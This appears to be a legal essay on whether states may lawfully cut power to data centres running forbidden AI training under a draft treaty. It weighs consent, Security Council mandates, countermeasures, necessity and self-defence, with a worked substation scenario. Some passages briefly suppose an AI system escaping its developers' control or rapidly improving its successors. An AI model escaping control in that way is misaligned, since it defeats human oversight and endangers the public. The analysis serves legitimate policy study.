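Consent is the best basis for acting against a treaty member, and under Article 20 a state can give it in advance. According to the Commission's commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), the state must give its consent freely and actually express it, so others cannot presume that it would have agreed if asked. Consent also covers only what the state agreed to. For example, a state that lets another's commercial aircraft cross its territory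 has not agreed to flights carrying troops.

MIRI's Article XII only partly meets this standard. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website "authorizes" protective actions, and members agree that these are not acts of aggression if properly conducted. A member would therefore struggle to argue that sabotaging its forbidden data centre was unlawful. But the article's examples are AI facilities and hardware, so the member could argue that it never agreed to the sabotage of a public substation. To cover power supplies shared with the public, the article would have to include them explicitly, preferably with a limit on how many people could lose power and for how long.

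A government about to lose its electricity would probably try to withdraw its consent. Australia and the Netherlands accept that force is lawful with the territorial state's agreement, but the positions they gave the UN do not address consent given years earlier and revoked just before the operation. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but scholars disagree about whether this kind of advance consent can justify force when the current government objects. Consent to operations below the level of force is more secure, because a state cannot normally escape a treaty obligation by changing its mind.

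MIRI's draft would keep Article XII in force against members that withdraw. This is defensible for limited sabotage, since the withdrawing state accepted the clause when it joined and treaties can make some duties outlast membership. Permanent permission for other states to use force is much harder to defend.

The argument from consent does not apply to a state that never joined the treaty, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not accepted them. One state's consent also does not bind its neighbours, so if a power cut would spread across a border, the enforcing state would need the agreement of every country affected.

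### A Security Council mandate

The UN Security Council can bind states outside the treaty. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures without force under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. A state that cut power within the terms of such a mandate would not act contrary to its obligations, so the norm would not prohibit this.

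The Security Council can act before an attack occurs. In resolution 1540 of 2004, it treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to the peace and imposed duties on every state. It could take the same view of superintelligence if enough governments shared MIRI's fears.

The main obstacle is the veto held by each of the five permanent members. The Council would almost certainly not authorise action against the United States or China, the two countries best able to build superintelligence. A mandate is more plausible against a smaller country that both of them wanted to stop. Even then, diplomats might have only days to agree on a text, and permission to stop training at a named site would not obviously include permission to black out a city. The Council could also order other states to stop selling the violator chips or electricity, which would avoid the question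 of force.

### Countermeasures

Without consent or a mandate, the enforcing state would most naturally call the power cut a countermeasure. The Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* allow countermeasures only against a state that has already broken an obligation, and only to make it comply (Articles 49 to 53). The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, allow the enforcing state to resume its own obligations afterwards. The injured state must normally demand compliance and give notice first. The countermeasure may not involve force or affect obligations that protect fundamental human rights.

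A brief power cut fits some of these conditions well, since operators can close a breaker again within minutes. Governments also accept countermeasures that directly disable the source of the harm. The Netherlands gives the example of shutting down networks that another state is using for a cyberattack. Norway would let a state skip the notice if giving it would stop the countermeasure from working. That exception would matter here, because a developer warned in advance could protect its power supply.

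If a private company ran the project, its government might deny having done anything wrong. A well-drafted treaty would therefore require members to prevent forbidden training on their territory, so that failing to prevent it would be the state's own breach.

A non-member has not broken the treaty, so the enforcing state would have to point to a rule binding all states that the non-member had violated. Norway holds that states have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable steps against serious harm to other states from their territory. It applies this duty to hazardous activities of any kind, so a government that knew of a dangerous training run and did nothing might breach it. But the United States, which would probably lead any enforcement, told the UN that it had not identified the state practice needed to establish such a general duty. The United States would have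 to abandon that position to use this argument.

States also disagree about who may respond. A forbidden training run could endanger every country without injuring any particular one, and Article 54 leaves open whether states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures. The commentary in the United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act* neither endorses nor rules out such countermeasures. Estonia told the UN that states can respond to malicious cyber operations individually or collectively. France rejected collective countermeasures in 2019, and Canada said in 2022 that it did not see enough state practice to support them.

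Scholars disagree too. Martin Dawidowicz surveyed the practice in a 2017 book and concluded that third states may take countermeasures to defend obligations owed to a wider community. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought that only an injured state could take them. Brazil doubts whether even the Commission's ordinary rules on countermeasures are customary law, and notes that several states have criticised countermeasures as prone to abuse. The Commission's commentary acknowledges that inequality between states makes abuse more likely.

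Treaty members may be able to avoid this dispute. Under Article 42 of the Commission's text, a state counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the other parties with respect to performing their own obligations. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind, where each side gives up weapons only because the others do. An AI treaty would work much the same way, since few governments would restrain their own developers while a rival raced ahead. Every member could then claim to be injured by any other member's violation.

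Germany also accepts that a state may explore another state's networks to plan a countermeasure, but only if the exploration itself meets the conditions for countermeasures. Access gained before any violation would not meet those conditions.

### Necessity

Necessity does not depend on an earlier wrong, so it could in principle justify action against a non-member. Under Article 25 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the act must be "the only way" to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the affected state or of the international community. A state that helped to create the danger cannot rely on necessity.

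Human survival is an essential interest, but it would be harder to show that the danger was imminent. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Hungary's claim that environmental dangers had justified suspending work on a dam project on the Danube. The court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is still "certain and inevitable". It rejected Hungary's claim because the dangers Hungary feared were uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them.

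A plea based on the danger of superintelligence faces a similar difficulty. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. A risk that large would justify strong precautions, but the harm is not certain and inevitable. Germany notes, following the Commission, that some uncertainty about the future does not rule out the plea if the available evidence clearly establishes the peril. The dispute would be about whether the evidence on superintelligence meets that standard.

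An enforcing state would need evidence about the project itself, for example that a model was rapidly improving its successors or that its developers were losing control of it. Proof that the project had exceeded the treaty's training limit would not be enough, because developers have already released models above that limit without catastrophe.

The most favourable precedent for an enforcing state is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground outside British territorial waters in 1967. Britain bombed the ship to burn the oil before it could spread. Salvage had failed, the danger was plain and no state protested. The International Law Commission treats the episode as an example of necessity. However, the bombing did not deprive another country's population of a service.

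This difference matters more as a blackout grows. The Netherlands names the electricity grid as an essential interest. It meant its own grid, but the target state could make the same claim about the grid under attack. An enforcing state would also have to show that sanctions, inspections and narrower sabotage could not work. If the enforcing state's own companies had supplied the chips or driven the race to build superintelligence, the target could argue that the enforcing state had contributed to the danger.

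Necessity also cannot justify breaking a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement. Brazil counts the ban on the use of force among them. Even if the plea succeeded, the enforcing state might have to compensate those who suffered losses, a question Article 27 leaves open.

### Self-defence against a future danger

MIRI relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, so the argument depends on self-defence being lawful before an attack begins.

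Australia takes one of the more permissive positions in the compendium. It holds that a state may act when an attacker is "clearly committed" to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively. MIRI could reasonably argue that the last opportunity to stop a superintelligence comes before anyone builds it. But Australia's test also requires an attacker, and a company that believes it can control its model has not committed to attacking anyone, even if that belief is reckless.

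Other governments are stricter. Germany says that striking a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack is not lawful self-defence, and Brazil rejects preventive self-defence altogether. Israel justified its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor as preventive self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

The self-defence argument would be stronger if a government had nearly finished preparing to use a powerful AI system to disarm its rivals, or if a system had escaped control and was already causing destruction from the data centre. Germany accepts that non-state actors can commit armed attacks, while Brazil recognises self-defence only against attacks attributable to a state. Neither country wrote its position with autonomous AI systems in mind.

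MIRI's draft treaty cannot expand the right of self-defense against states that reject the treaty. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. Among states that join the treaty, the promise not to treat protective action as aggression is better understood as consent to that action.

### Whether an excused breach is "contrary to" an obligation

A state that takes a countermeasure fails to perform an obligation, but the failure is not legally wrongful. The infrastructure norm applies to activity "contrary to" a state's obligations, and lawyers could disagree about whether that phrase covers a lawful countermeasure.

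There is a good textual argument that the norm covers even lawful countermeasures. Article 22 describes a countermeasure as an act "not in conformity with" an obligation, and the United Nations commentary adds that the obligation remains in force while the countermeasure lasts. CCDCOE's *Circumstances precluding wrongfulness* quotes the Commission, which describes such a circumstance as a "shield" against an otherwise well-founded claim of breach. The 2015 experts also wrote "internationally wrongful acts" in paragraph 13(c), on the use of a state's territory, but chose different words for 13(f). If the difference was deliberate, states should spare critical infrastructure under the norm even when they have a lawful excuse for attacking it.

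On the opposite reading, a valid justification makes the act no longer contrary to the obligation. The United States defines countermeasures in the compendium as acts that "would otherwise be contrary" to a state's obligations. An arbitral tribunal in a case against Venezuela similarly said that a breach exists only if no circumstance precludes wrongfulness. The legal scholar Vidmar distinguishes a justification, which prevents the act from being wrongful, from an excuse, which leaves it wrongful but spares the wrongdoer from responsibility. The Commission's phrase "circumstances precluding wrongfulness" suggests justification, although the scholar Vaughan Lowe argued that the Commission could have called the conduct wrongful but excused, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Key debates*.

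The second reading is better because, under paragraph 15 of the 2021 United Nations report, the norms do not prohibit otherwise lawful action. That paragraph applies to all the norms, and it outweighs an inference from a difference in wording. A lawful countermeasure therefore does not violate the infrastructure norm.

The first reading still describes the enforcing state's practical position. Under the Commission's commentary, a state that relies on one of these circumstances must prove that it applies. A state that cut another's power would therefore look like a violator until it showed that it had met the conditions for a countermeasure. The problem is smaller for self-defence because a state that lawfully defends itself is, in the words of the United Nations volume, "not, even potentially" in breach of the ban on force. It is greatest for necessity, where the target may have done nothing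 wrong.

### Duties to the people who lose power

When a state violates the treaty by training a forbidden model, its residents keep their rights. Article 50 of the Commission's text bars countermeasures from affecting obligations to protect fundamental human rights. The same principle limits the other justifications. Self-defence does not excuse violations of rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency, such as the right to life. A government's consent to losing a substation does not waive its residents' rights.

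In one investment dispute, for example, an American company complained that a Mexican tax on certain soft drinks violated its rights as an investor. Mexico argued that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States. The tribunal held that the trade agreement gave investors rights of their own, which Mexico could not take away through a countermeasure against their government. Human rights belong to individuals even more clearly than investors' rights do.

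A Security Council mandate would not automatically remove these duties either. In a 2011 case about detention in Iraq, the European Court of Human Rights presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it clearly says so.

It is harder to say how much the enforcing state owes to people abroad. It may deny that they are under its jurisdiction, and the law on this is unsettled for remote cyber operations. But Article 50 gives them some protection by limiting which countermeasures are lawful. The Commission's commentary draws on a 1997 statement about economic sanctions, in which a UN human rights committee distinguished pressure on a governing elite from suffering inflicted on the most vulnerable. A short outage does not necessarily violate anyone's rights, but the risk is much greater if the state knows that the outage will affect hospitals, water pumps or people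 who depend on medical equipment at home.

### Data centres in wartime

Wartime law can permit attacks on data centres that would be unlawful in peacetime. On 1 March 2026 drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented deliberate targeting of commercial data centres in a military operation, but Just Security said one of the strikes may have been aimed at something else.

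The debate widened in October after attacks in Russia and Ukraine. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes the attacks as part of a new front in war. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications the two governments gave and the legal questions they raised. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) sets out the basic test of military contribution and advantage, which also applies to power grids.

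A data centre that processes targeting data for an army could meet that test. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) accepts that commercial data centres supporting military AI may sometimes be lawful targets. But the facts are often missing. The Intercept (2026) reported that outsiders could not tell whether the Amazon sites served military customers, civilian ones or both. Brazil states in the compendium that, in cases of doubt, an attacker must presume that normally civilian computer infrastructure is not contributing to military action.

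A forbidden AI project might fail this test even during a war. Training a dangerous model does not contribute to military action unless the armed forces use the model or are about to. A much less dangerous data centre that stored an army's maps could be a lawful target, because the test depends on military use, not danger to humanity.

Bombing the data centre in peacetime might start an armed conflict and make wartime law apply, but the enforcing state would still need a justification under the UN Charter.

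Governments can reduce the danger to civilians by deciding in advance where to put data centres. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) argues that peacetime decisions about location and protection may determine the risks civilians face in a war. Euronews' *Why are data centres becoming military targets?* (2026) cites a UN adviser who wants Europe to slow down its "AI factories". For treaty enforcement, a separate electricity supply would matter at least as much as distance from a city.

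### Three ways to stop a 300-megawatt site

Suppose inspectors find AI training that violates a treaty at a data centre drawing 300 megawatts, and another state decides to cut the site's power by hacking. In the first case, the site has its own generators, which serve nobody else. In the second, it shares a 700-megawatt substation with the public, so shutting the substation down also cuts 400 megawatts of public load and leaves 200,000 households without electricity for six hours. In the third, the operation blacks out the whole region.

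| Test | Own generators | Shared substation | Regional blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the norm, leaving legality aside | Probably not met if the site only trains models and nothing breaks | Met | Met |
| Consent in the treaty | Sufficient if it covers sabotage of the site | Sufficient only if it clearly covers shared supplies | Very doubtful |
| Security Council mandate | Sufficient | Sufficient if its terms extend to the substation | Possible in law, unlikely in practice |
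| Countermeasure | Available against a member in breach | Doubtful | Unavailable if the blackout amounts to force |
| Necessity | Possible with strong evidence of imminent danger | Doubtful, and fails if a narrower option exists | Fails |
| Self-defence | Only against an actual or imminent armed attack | Same condition, and the outage must be proportionate | Same conditions, much harder to meet |

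Shutting down the project's own generators could comply with the norm. If the site serves no customers and the hackers stop the generators without breaking them, the norm's wording probably does not apply. The wider reading does apply if the target state has designated the site as critical infrastructure and the hackers wreck a turbine, and the operation would then also be closer to a use of force. The enforcing state should therefore aim for a clean shutdown that endangers no workers, and should be able to justify it by the target's consent under the treaty or as a valid countermeasure. Against a state outside the treaty, it would need a Security Council mandate or a strong case for necessity, unless it took the British view of sovereignty and could also show that the operation was not an unlawful intervention.

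A single shutdown might achieve little. A 300-megawatt site could run about 230,000 of Nvidia's H100s, enough on MIRI's figures to reach the treaty's training limit in under an hour and a half. Developers also save their progress during training, so they could resume soon after restarting the generators. The enforcing state would have to keep the site off until inspectors could secure the chips, and its justification would have to hold for that whole period.

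Cutting power at a substation that the project shares with the public would violate the norm in most circumstances. In this scenario, public customers account for 57 per cent of the lost load, and the outage is about the size of the first Ukrainian blackout. If the enforcing state knew that households shared the supply, it could not plausibly call the public's loss of power accidental.

The operation might also fail to stop the project, because backup generators could keep the data centre running while the households lost power. A customer that draws 300 megawatts from a substation would normally have its own lines and circuit breakers. If hackers could open only those breakers, shutting down the whole substation would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

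The operation could comply only if the state had agreed to this kind of outage in the treaty, or the Security Council had authorised it. It would also have to be the narrowest way to stop the training, and hospitals and people with medical equipment at home would need another source of power. A countermeasure could be argued for against a member that had not specifically consented, since six hours without electricity probably falls short of force in CCDCOE's view. But some people in the 200,000 households would almost certainly depend on the supply for their health, so it would be difficult to show that fundamental rights were unaffected.

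Causing a regional blackout would not comply with the norm on any realistic facts. On Norway's view it could amount to force, which would rule out a countermeasure. A plea of necessity would fail because the blackout would seriously impair an essential interest of the target state. Consent given by treaty would have to be extraordinarily broad to cover a blackout, and it would not extend to neighbouring countries if the failure spread. The remaining possibilities are a Security Council mandate that expressly accepted such harm, or self-defence against an attack grave enough to make a blackout proportionate.

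A regional blackout could also reverse the two states' legal positions. Norway says that a cyber operation that severely damages or disables critical infrastructure may be an armed attack. If the target state took that view, it could claim the right to use force in self-defense against the state trying to enforce the treaty.
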